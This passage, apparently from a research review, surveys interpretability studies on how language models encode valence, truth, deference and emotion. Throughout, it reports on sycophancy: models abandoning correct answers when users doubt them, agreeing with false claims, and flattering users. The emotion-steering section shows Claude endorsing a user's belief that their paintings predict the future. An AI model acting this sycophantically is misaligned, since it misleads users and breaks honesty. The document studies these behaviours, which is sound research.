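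Lu and colleagues repeated the main tests on five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. All eight models had a judgement axis in their middle layers. In every model, steering along it changed judgements of both values and headlines and made coherent hallucinations on the factual questions more common. The alphabet result comes from only four models, all Qwen, because the researchers excluded models that got less than 80% right without steering.

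### Correlated coordinates are not the same direction

A correlation of 0.995 sounds as if the judgement axis and the truth axis were practically identical, but two perpendicular directions can give nearly the same result. Suppose true statements cluster around the point (10, 10) in a plane and false ones around (−10, −10), each scattering by 1 unit independently in both coordinates. Each coordinate then has a variance of 10² + 1² = 101, and their covariance is 100, so the correlation is

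100 / 101 ≈ 0.99

The horizontal and vertical axes are perpendicular, but either one separates true from false. The high correlation only reflects the large gap between the clusters along both directions.

Lu and colleagues also compared the directions themselves by correlating the entries of each pair of vectors. This correlation is nearly the same as the cosine when the entries average close to zero. For Qwen2.5 14B, it was 0.640 between judgement and truth and 0.556 between judgement and valence, which as cosines would correspond to angles of about 50 and 56 degrees. The table gives both measures for all eight models.

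| Model | Valence: coordinates | Valence: directions | Truth: coordinates | Truth: directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
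| Mistral 7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |

These overlaps are still large, many times the 0.02 or less typical of random directions. They support a substantial shared component, but they are also consistent with substantial signals specific to truth or to valence. Lu and colleagues say that the axis is not identical to the directions from individual tasks.

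The choice of words also weakens the valence comparison. A quarter of the 80 valenced word pairs were about knowledge, including "true" and "false", "correct" and "incorrect", and "accurate" and "inaccurate". Another pair was "support" and "oppose". The valence axis therefore came partly from words about truth and agreement, which makes some overlap between "good" and "true" almost inevitable. A list without these words would be a better test.

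### A scale of judgement, or a signal for "yes"

The tasks also all use one end of the scale for the affirmative answer, whether that means supporting a statement, calling a headline positive, calling a claim right, or answering yes to a question. The last activation before the answer must carry information about that answer, so an axis found there might mark a coming "yes" rather than a belief that something is good or true.

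The controls rule out the simplest version of this objection, because a preference for the letter A can't explain why the same push also raises numerical ratings or changes the conclusion of a written argument. The word pairs are the best evidence that the axis represents more than a yes-or-no answer, since choosing "gain" over "loss" doesn't involve agreeing with anybody. The link to truth is more vulnerable to the objection, because in the letter-order task the model should answer "right" for every statement it believes.

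Reversing the question would distinguish an axis of belief from an axis for "yes". If the model has to say whether a statement is *wrong*, the correct answer for a true statement is "no". True statements should then stay at the same end of a belief axis but move to the other end of a "yes" axis. For letters and sums, Lu and colleagues always asked whether the statement was right or wrong, with "right" as the affirmative answer.

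Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, did reverse the question for a related direction in Qwen3-8B. They wanted a signal for whether the model is on the right track. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden requirement, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Their value axis is the difference between activations just before and just after the text meets the requirement, once the player has worked out what it is.

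After a model had attempted a hard mathematics problem, researchers asked it whether its answer was correct. Its activations lay farther along the value axis for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the order reversed. Steering the model towards high value also made it say "yes" more often to the first kind of question and less often to the second, so the axis doesn't simply encode "yes". This result comes from a different model and task than the Valence-Assent Axis, so it doesn't settle what that axis encodes. But it shows that a model can have a general evaluative direction whose relation to "yes" and "no" reverses with the question.

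Jiang and colleagues also found a connection between preference and confidence. They trained 50 versions of the model to pick one word from lists of unrelated items. After training, the preferred word ranked highest on the value axis in 36% of trials, up from 21% before. They then asked 20 of these models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables while solving coding problems. The models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they also do when steered towards high value. Using other words had no such effect, and models trained to avoid a word showed the opposite change.

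This is close to what the shared-scale view predicts, because an arbitrary preference seems to have made the models more confident in unrelated work. However, shorter code with fewer comments is only an indirect sign of confidence, and it doesn't show that the code was less correct. The preferred words also gained value in the model's own text, but not in the same way when they appeared in the user's message. The axis therefore seems to reflect how the model rates its own progress, and approval of a user might not affect it at all.

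In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models to solve mazes for reward and derived vectors by comparing activations from rewarded and punished attempts. After training, these vectors clearly separated pleasant emotion concepts from unpleasant ones, while vectors derived the same way before training hardly did. Reward training may therefore connect success at a task to a broader distinction between good and bad, though this result is not direct evidence about factual truth.

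### Assent is not truth, and valence is not warmth

Even if the Valence-Assent Axis is more than a signal for "yes", it may show what a model accepts rather than what is true. Using the letter-order statements, Lu and colleagues tested how well positions along the axis predicted the model's own answers and how well they predicted the correct ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen "right" statement scores above a randomly chosen "wrong" one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5 3B, the figure was 0.999 for the model's answers and 0.719 for the correct ones. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 1.000 and 0.706. When these models answered incorrectly, positions along the axis usually matched the model's answer rather than the correct one.

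The largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, was an exception. It answered only 78% of the statements correctly, but the positions of its activations on the axis predicted the correct answers almost perfectly (0.999) and its own answers less well (0.938). Its activations therefore still separated true from false on some statements that it got wrong. The axis may mean different things in different models, and "assent" describes it better in the smaller ones.

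The same ambiguity affects other measures of truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines whether probes that predict correct answers detect correctness or the model's own judgement of its answer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that instructing a model to evaluate correctness changes its truth directions and how well they carry over to other material. A truth axis derived from statements about letter order, with one fixed instruction, may therefore be a poor guide to how a model represents medical facts. A single axis may also be insufficient, since *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites.

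An axis of assent could still explain some of the errors of warm models. If warm training pushed a model towards assent, the model would accept more of its users' beliefs, true or false, so it should make fewer mistakes when the user is right. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophancy results can't show whether this happens, because they come from users who stated wrong answers.

Errors on plain questions are harder to explain this way. Lu and colleagues expect their axis to have little influence when a model has no claim to endorse or reject, such as when it calculates 3 + 8. A medical question with no suggested answer seems similar. The model might weigh several possible answers, but a push that made all of them more acceptable would not obviously favour a wrong one. Yet warm training raised errors most on such medical questions.

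Valence, the other half of the axis, also differs from warmth. In these experiments, valence belongs to the thing being judged, such as a word, a policy or a headline, while warmth is a quality of how the model addresses someone. A doctor, for example, can deliver terrible news kindly. The valenced word list did include "kind" and "cruel", but classifying "kind" as a positive word is different from writing a kind reply. To connect the axis to warm chatbots, researchers would need to extract a warmth vector from replies, measure its overlap with the axis, and check whether adding that vector changes the model's acceptance of true and false claims.

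### When one kind of "good" leaks into another

People use "good" for kind deeds, correct sentences and expensive watches, and have little trouble keeping these meanings apart. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models also keep them apart. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very moral to very immoral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set paired the same actions with objects of different prices. Human ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05 across the first set.

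In many models, moral content affected ratings of grammar or price. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77. It gave 9.29, also for grammar, to a sentence about spending one's "retirement saving" on clean water for villages, despite the missing "s". Eleven models confused grammar with morality to a significant degree, and 19 confused price with morality. Grammar and price had little influence on moral ratings.

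The activations showed a similar overlap. Cho and colleagues extracted difference-of-means vectors for each kind of value and computed every sentence's coordinates along them. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical coordinates correlated at 0.75. The relation between morality and price changed sign within the same model, from 0.37 at layer 9 to −0.80 at layer 17, so an overlap figure from one layer can be misleading.

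To see whether this affected the ratings, the researchers intervened on the moral direction while the model judged grammar or price. If d is the moral direction with length 1, they changed each activation x to

x′ = x − 2(d·x)d

This reverses the moral coordinate and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Subtracting the coordinate once, which removes it, did not work reliably. Reversing it brought grammar ratings closer to human ratings and price ratings closer to real prices. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Judgements of unrelated properties, such as animal size, did not change. Here the overlap causes errors in the model's ordinary behaviour, whereas the false arguments in Lu and colleagues' experiments appeared under artificial steering.

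However, large closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost none of this confusion in their ratings. Step-by-step reasoning also removed the grammar confusion in all 11 affected models and the price confusion in 15 of 19. Ordinary interference therefore seems weak enough for models to overcome by reasoning, unlike the strong pushes that made models invent arguments.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the cause was moral value or simply how pleasant a sentence was. They wrote morally neutral scenes, from sinking into a hot bath to finding a dead rat behind a cupboard, and again varied the grammar and the price of a nearby object. Pleasantness influenced grammar ratings much less than morality did, with an average correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.37, and its effect was significant in only one of the 11 models, Gemma 3 4B. The results for price were mixed, with pleasantness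 having a significant effect in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, its correlation with price ratings was 0.85, higher than morality's 0.73.

This counts against the strongest form of the shared-scale view. If every kind of good lay on one line, a pleasant scene should raise grammar ratings about as much as a noble deed does. Several overlapping scales would fit the results better. Warmth might still be one of the scales that interfere, because people judge it by whether someone means well, which is closer to moral goodness than to physical comfort. Cho and colleagues did not test factual truth, but their design could be adapted to do so by replacing good and bad grammar with true and false statements in warm and cold wording.

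## The view that truthfulness and deference have separate directions

A model's answer may also shift to match a user's view without any change in what the model represents as true. On this view, truthfulness and deference, the tendency to adopt a position because the user holds it, have separate directions. Training that made a model more deferential would then lead to more false answers, but only when a user suggested them. Several teams have looked for such a separation, and most found at least a partial one. None measured warmth, so their results apply to warm chatbots only indirectly.

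### Two directions in the same attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They put questions from TruthfulQA to two small models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and replied to each answer with mild doubt, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They counted an exchange as sycophantic if the model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

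The researchers trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head to distinguish sycophantic exchanges from those in which the model kept its correct answer. Each probe's weights gave a sycophancy direction for its head. They also trained probes on whole layers. The probe on Gemma's residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate, but steering the residual stream left Gemma's sycophancy almost unchanged. Steering a small set of heads in the middle layers worked better. These heads attended mostly to the user's expression of doubt and to the model's own apology at the start of its second answer.

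They then compared each head's sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work, which separates true from false answers to single questions. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged −0.22 ± 0.12. Of the 32 heads that best predicted sycophancy, 32% were also among the 32 that best predicted truthfulness.

Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made its answers more accurate, both before and after the user's challenge, but had little effect on how often it gave up correct answers. Steering it away from sycophancy made it give up fewer correct answers, with little effect on accuracy. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as strong evidence that two processes are distinct.

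The directions are not fully independent, however. Their cosine averages −0.22 over 32 heads, which corresponds to an angle of about 103 degrees. A head in Gemma 3 4B outputs 256 numbers, so two random directions in one head typically have a cosine of about 1/√256, or 0.06, in size. Random cosines would be positive about as often as negative, so their average over 32 heads would typically be only about 0.06/√32, or 0.01, in size. The measured overlap is therefore real, though modest. The negative sign makes sense because the sycophancy direction points towards abandoning a correct answer.

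The sets of heads also overlap more than chance would predict. Gemma 3 4B has 272 heads, so two random sets of 32 would share about 4 (32 × 32 / 272). The actual sets share about 10. These numbers fit Genadi and colleagues' description of the directions as "partially overlapping yet largely separable".

The steering evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages because the test was small. Each reported percentage matches a whole number of questions out of 164, about a fifth of TruthfulQA. The table gives those counts with and without steering against sycophancy in the attention heads.

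| Model | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unsteered | 35 of 86 | 19 of 78 |
| Gemma, steered | 31 of 90 | 29 of 74 |
| Llama, unsteered | 44 of 85 | 20 of 79 |
| Llama, steered | 21 of 84 | 18 of 80 |

In Llama, steering clearly made the model keep more of its correct answers and had almost no effect on how often it corrected wrong ones, as would be expected if the directions were separate. In Gemma, steering hardly changed the number of correct answers given up, but the model corrected more of its mistakes, which raised the accuracy of its second answers from 42.6% to 53.6%. The sycophancy direction therefore seems to have affected truthfulness too in Gemma, the model in which the researchers compared the two directions.

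### Agreeing with truths, agreeing with falsehoods, and praising

Sycophantic and genuine agreement can produce the same text. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models also represent them the same way internally. The study compared sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim; genuine agreement, in which it repeats a true one; and sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user.

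The data independently vary whether the user is right, whether the response agrees, and whether it praises the user. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6, and the response agrees or disagrees, with or without a compliment such as "You are brilliant." The user is a professor, so any praise for subtraction is excessive. Other sets use simple facts, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. Some responses include phrases that resemble praise, such as "You are not exceptional", so that the praise direction can't simply pick up certain words.

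The researchers kept only questions the model reliably answered correctly, so that mistakes caused by missing knowledge would not be counted as sycophancy. In a neutral prompt, the correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as any other, and the model had to give it in at least 80% of 50 attempts.

For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from activations at the end of the response. In the early layers of their main model, Qwen3 30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The two vectors began to diverge around layer 10, and their cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 30. The praise vector's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

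The model seems to register first that a response agrees with the user and only later whether it agrees with something true. But this doesn't require a special direction for sycophancy. Suppose that agreeing with the user shifts the activation by a vector a and disagreeing by −a, while a true response shifts it by t and a false one by −t. Genuine agreement is then at a + t and sycophantic agreement at a − t. If all four combinations are equally common, the two difference-of-means vectors point along a + t and a − t. Their dot product is

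(a + t)·(a − t) = |a|² − |t|²

The two vectors are almost identical when t is much shorter than a, and perpendicular when t and a are equally long. A single agreement signal, combined with a truth signal that grows stronger with depth, could therefore produce the whole drop from 0.99 to 0.07.

That would still support some separation, since the model would track agreement and truth as different things. But the dot product is zero for any a and t of equal length, whatever the angle between them, so the near-zero cosine at layer 25 doesn't show that agreement and truth are themselves perpendicular.

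Steering seemed to show that the behaviours can be changed separately. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector to Qwen3 30B raised sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the other two behaviours by only about 1 point. Subtracting the genuine-agreement vector lowered genuine agreement by 8.7 points and changed the others by less than half a point.

But a single agreement signal could also have produced these results. Before steering, the model accepted nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Adding a general push towards agreement would therefore mostly make it accept more false claims, and subtracting that push would mostly make it reject more true ones.

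A harder test on TruthfulQA questions left more room for agreement rates to change. Without steering, 49.8% of the model's answers agreed with a user's misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 points, or 9% and 3% of their starting values. Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and agreement with misinformation by 0.9. These effects are small, but they are better evidence that the directions are separate than the larger effects in the controlled test.

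Of the three behaviours, praise is the closest to warmth. Steering praise in Qwen3 30B changed the rates of agreement by less than half a point on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same steering raised praise by 38.8 points but also changed one kind of agreement by an average of 7.9 points. A model can apparently become more flattering without agreeing much more often, but praise and agreement are harder to separate in some models than in others.

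### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

A different kind of experiment traces the user's opinion through the model. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and checked their results in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

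They used activation patching. They ran the model with and without the user's opinion, copied the activation at the last word position from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether the model went back to the correct answer. Repeating this at every layer shows the layer at which the opinion begins to affect the answer. As a control, they swapped the labels of two options, so that the correct answer became (B) without anyone suggesting it.

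In the control, patching had little effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. With a stated opinion, patching had an effect from around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the model starts to retrieve its answer, and then biases what it retrieves.

A small set of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Probes on these heads could read the user's suggested answer but were poor at reading the correct one. Disabling the heads removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly reduced accuracy when the user stated no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion signal was spread over more heads. These results are some of the best evidence for separation because they identify parts of the model that matter for deference but not much for knowledge.

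*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) seems to be evidence against this view. It ranked attention heads in twelve models, once by their importance for sycophancy and once by their importance for factual lying. Depending on the model, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, with a median of 67%. This overlap is far above chance, even though the two rankings came from different questions.

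Chen and colleagues' results suggest one way to reconcile these findings. They found that heads in later layers carry whichever answer the model is about to give, correct or not. If many of the shared heads do this, sycophancy and lying may overlap because both end in producing an answer, even if they begin differently. To test this, researchers would need to check what the shared heads carry in the same models.

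Deference may have more than one mechanism. Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer. Genadi and colleagues used this kind of doubt, so their sycophancy direction may not apply when a user states a false belief. Searches for a single direction for giving in under pressure have had mixed results. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failure, while *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports success in larger models.

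The evidence from truth probes is more ambiguous. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then tested them on answers that Llama 3.3 70B had changed to please a user. The probes scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sycophantic falsehoods therefore look different from ordinary ones inside the model. But the probes should have marked those answers as false if an ordinary truth signal had stayed unchanged while the model deferred.

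### Sycophancy about facts and about opinions

Truth and deference may be separate in one model but not in another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared two forms of deference in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim but then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model starts out neutral or critical and then adopts the user's opinion.

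The researchers generated 3,000 conversation openings of each kind and ended each with one of ten objections, such as "That's definitely wrong." GPT-5 then labelled the models' replies. After the researchers balanced the data for length, each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples. A human checker agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample.

At the layers used for steering, the vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy were almost aligned in Gemma (cosine 0.84) and nearly perpendicular in Llama (−0.11). The table shows how well probes and steering vectors made from one kind of sycophancy worked on the same kind and on the other. Probe scores use the scale from 0.5 to 1, and the steering figures are the range, in percentage points, over which a vector could move the rate of sycophancy.

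| Model | Sycophancy tested | Probe, same kind | Probe, other kind | Steering, same kind | Steering, other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, a vector built from conversations about opinions changed factual sycophancy almost as much as one built specifically to change it. In Llama, vectors and probes built for one kind of sycophancy worked much less well on the other. Applying Llama's two vectors separately also worked better than applying one vector made from both. Without spoiling the replies, the researchers could reduce opinion sycophancy to 7% with separate vectors, compared with 14% with the combined vector, and factual sycophancy to 9%, compared with 11%.

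An opinion question has no correct answer for the model to abandon, so a direction that works equally well for opinions and facts, as in Gemma, probably represents deference to the user more than saying something false. In Llama, factual sycophancy must involve something that opinion sycophancy lacks, which could be truth. The cosine between the truth and sycophancy directions in one model, or for one kind of question, may therefore be a poor predictor of the cosine for another.

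The models' wording could also explain some of the difference. Baez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words of the replies, not the activations. In Gemma, it scored 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, almost as high as the probes. Gemma often gives in with stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" whatever the subject, so its shared direction may partly encode those phrases. In Llama, the text classifier scored lower, at 0.88 and 0.84, so the probes added more beyond what the wording revealed.

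### Less agreement without more mistakes

If truthfulness and deference have separate directions, it should be possible to make a model less deferential without making it less accurate. The Skeptic and Judge vectors from Kelkar and colleagues offer a partial test. They reduced sycophancy even though they had low cosine similarity with a vector built specifically for sycophancy.

The sycophancy test used 300 philosophical questions on which the user had stated a view. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time. The Skeptic vector lowered this by 9.6 percentage points and the Judge vector by 9.3, slightly more than the purpose-built vector's 8.9. Qwen 3 32B sided with the user 84% of the time without steering, and the reductions were 18.1 points for Skeptic, 4.4 for Judge and 20.9 for the purpose-built vector. The 98% figure given earlier for Qwen measures how much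 the vectors weakened its preference for the agreeing answer, which didn't always change its choice.

The researchers checked whether the vectors had made Qwen contradict everything by asking it about eight true claims and eight false ones, such as the claim that water is a chemical element. Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times with the Skeptic vector, with the Judge vector, with the purpose-built vector, and without steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, 13 answers were correct and three were unclear.

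This result shows that the model doesn't disagree with everything, but it may still have lost some accuracy. Training models to be warmer raised error rates by about 7 percentage points, and a model that got 7% of such questions wrong would still have a 31% chance of answering all 16 correctly. The claims were also easy, and the grader was another AI system that knew which vector had produced each reply.

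The results in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) suggest that steering a model away from sycophancy could slightly reduce its accuracy. Buchan had users take both sides of each topic with Llama 3 8B, since a model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably deferring. Steering the model with a difference-of-means vector pointing from agreement to disagreement reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Both rates had started above 90%.

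Buchan found that the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied largely different regions, but that the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. This fits the simple model of agreement and truth described earlier, in which subtracting all agreement from all disagreement gives a vector along −a, which pushes against every kind of agreement. A steering vector can therefore affect both kinds of agreement even if the model represents them separately.

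### Deference and praise are not warmth

The main objection to using these studies to explain warm chatbots is that they don't measure warmth. They only separate truth from deference, or deference from praise. A warmth vector could be perpendicular to truth, like the praise vector in the best cases, or it could overlap with both truth and agreement. Ogasawara and colleagues steered warmth and sycophancy together, but their result doesn't show how either trait relates to truth.

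Praise is a poor proxy for warmth. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of a person's qualities, performance or work. "That is a brilliant insight" is praise, while "I understand why you feel that way" validates a feeling without evaluating the person or their work. The warm training text in the Oxford study was full of such validation, which may be much closer to agreement than praise is.

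Persona vectors for peaceable roles are somewhat closer to warmth. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator, each role raised its rate of sycophancy by less than 2 points. The Judge vector was more similar to Peacekeeper (cosine 0.65) than to Skeptic or Devil's Advocate, yet steering towards Judge reduced sycophancy and steering towards Peacekeeper did not. A conciliatory manner does not seem to have increased deference much in this model, although nobody measured how warm its replies became.

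Buchan's study found a more mixed result with a prompt that told Llama 3 8B to act as a friend in a casual conversation and share its genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis. On topics where the model tended to take both sides, it agreed with 93% of the statements under this prompt, compared with 5% under a neutral one. It still accepted fewer than 6% of plainly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat. Friendliness may therefore have made the model much more agreeable about matters of taste without affecting its answers about well-known facts. But the prompt also asked for an opinion, which could also explain the change.

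Separate directions also don't explain why the warm models made more errors on plain medical questions, where no user had suggested an answer to defer to. If truthfulness and deference are separate, either warmth must have caused those errors through something other than deference, or the training must have changed something besides warmth.

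## The view that warmth acts through agreement and emotion

Warmth could make a model's answers less true even if the model encodes warmth and truth along separate directions. A warmer model may be more likely to agree and less likely to criticise, and both habits can change what it writes without changing how it represents truth. Similarly, someone may know that a friend's poem is bad and still mention only the one good line.

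On this view, truth and deference have separate directions, but warmth is connected to deference. Warm models should then make errors mainly by accepting false claims or failing to point out faults. Most of the evidence concerns emotion rather than warmth, and the main study examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How Anthropic extracted 171 emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started from a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th word position onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

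They cleaned the averages in two steps. First they subtracted the mean over all the emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common. Then they recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components that accounted for half of the variance there. They removed these components from every vector. If u is an emotion's average after the first step, and p₁ to p_K are the neutral components, each of length 1, the emotion vector is

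v = u − (u·p₁)p₁ − … − (u·p_K)p_K

The vector for "loving" is therefore perpendicular to the main ways in which unemotional text varies. It may still reflect other things that loving stories share, such as talk of family. Sofroniew and colleagues say some confounds probably remain.

The vectors form a pattern familiar from psychology. Their first principal component correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, which is how intense or activated an emotion is. For example, "enthusiastic" and "outraged" are high in arousal, while "nostalgic" is low.

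The vectors came from stories, but they also carry some information about Claude's manner in conversation. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the tone a good reply would take. In all eight, activation along the "loving" vector rose between the end of the user's message and the position just before Claude's reply. Across emotions, activation at that position correlated at 0.87 with activation in the reply.

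Yet several of those replies were far from sycophantic, so the "loving" vector can evidently be active while Claude tells people they are wrong. Claude told a user who had put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that it was concerned about the decision, and told another, who was ignoring chest pains, that it needed to be direct.

### Making Claude more loving, and less

Sofroniew and colleagues first looked at replies to users who described very unlikely events. One user believed their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The "loving" vector was most active where Claude acknowledged the comfort the user took in this, and less active where it gently explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

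To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered Claude with emotion vectors in conversations where the user pushed back and Claude could keep its position or give in. They scored the replies for sycophancy and for harshness, meaning unnecessary criticism or negativity. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy. Subtracting any of them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made the replies harsher but did not always reduce sycophancy, because the effect on sycophancy depended on the strength of the steering.

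In one example, a user writes that they painted a flood six months before it happened and painted a person before meeting them. They believe their paintings predict the future and are scared to paint disasters. The table summarises Claude's replies. A strength of 0.1 means the added vector was a tenth as long as a typical activation at that layer.

| Steering | Response to the claim | Response to the user |
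|---|---|---|
| None | Explains it as coincidence and selective memory, and suggests a test with a dated painting and a witness | Calls the fear real and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety |
| "Loving", +0.1 | Suggests "extraordinary intuition" and proposes no test | Calls the paintings a gift and encourages hopeful subjects |
| "Loving", −0.1 | Raises similar objections and says that proof should be "trivial" | Doesn't mention the fear |
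| "Calm", −0.1 | Attributes it to false memories and biased selection | Swears, declares the user psychotic and demands that they see a psychiatrist |

With "loving" added, the reply contains none of the objections in the ordinary reply. Much of the change is therefore a loss of criticism, as this view predicts. But Claude also makes a new, dubious claim, that artists often see what is coming because they pay attention differently. We can't tell from the text whether Claude still represented the user's belief as false when it wrote this.

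In the reply with "calm" subtracted, Claude no longer indulges the user, but it diagnoses psychosis from a few sentences. This reply would score better on sycophancy but might not score better on accuracy, which is a reason not to treat sycophancy as the opposite of truthfulness.

### Fewer words of doubt

The "loving" vector also directly affects word choice, which may be part of the explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues measured this effect by multiplying each emotion vector by the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every possible next word. The "loving" vector raised the scores of "loved", "treasure" and a heart symbol. The five entries it lowered most included "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", which writers use to distance themselves from a claim. If the model becomes less likely to express doubt, it may endorse claims it would otherwise have questioned.

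This is suggestive, but it shows very little about truth. The calculation leaves out what the last third of the layers would do to the vector before the model chose a word. "Supposedly" and "allegedly" also convey suspicion, so a loving speaker might avoid them because of their tone. Claude can also reject a claim without either word, for example by writing that the paintings are a coincidence. The "happy" and "calm" vectors increased sycophancy too, although the five words that each lowered most include none of this kind.

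A stronger test would stop a vector from changing the scores of particular words and see whether its effect on behaviour disappears. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, tried something similar for refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 21 words typical of refusing or complying, such as "can't", "sorry" and "here", and froze their scores at the values they had for the first word of the reply. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26%. Freezing the scores of 21 random words made no difference.

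Sun and colleagues then repeated this while steering the model slightly towards low arousal, which makes it refuse more. It refused 90% of requests when the words' scores could vary and 44% when they were frozen. They conclude that steering works through these words. But steering still raised refusals from 26% to 44% with the scores frozen, an increase of 18 points, compared with 3.5 points when the scores could vary. Some of the 18-point increase may come from the frozen values themselves, which steering had presumably already altered. The experiment shows that these words strongly affect refusal, but not that emotion steering acts only through them.

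It is also unclear whether the explanation extends to sycophancy. Sun and colleagues measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a letter. A change in the probability of "sorry" or "here" can hardly explain why a model picks B over A.

### Less cheer and blunter replies after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Just before replying, the post-trained model had higher activation along vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lower activation along "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic". Activation along "spiteful" was also lower, so the shift was towards low arousal as well as low valence. The shift was nearly the same for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (correlation 0.90).

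The replies became blunter at the same time. One user had withdrawn from friends and family because only the AI seemed to listen. The earlier version said it was honoured by the user's trust before raising a concern about isolation. The finished model began by saying it needed to be honest and called the user's situation a warning sign. When another user called the AI "basically perfect", the earlier version said it was flattered but disagreed, while the finished model said the praise was inaccurate and made it uncomfortable.

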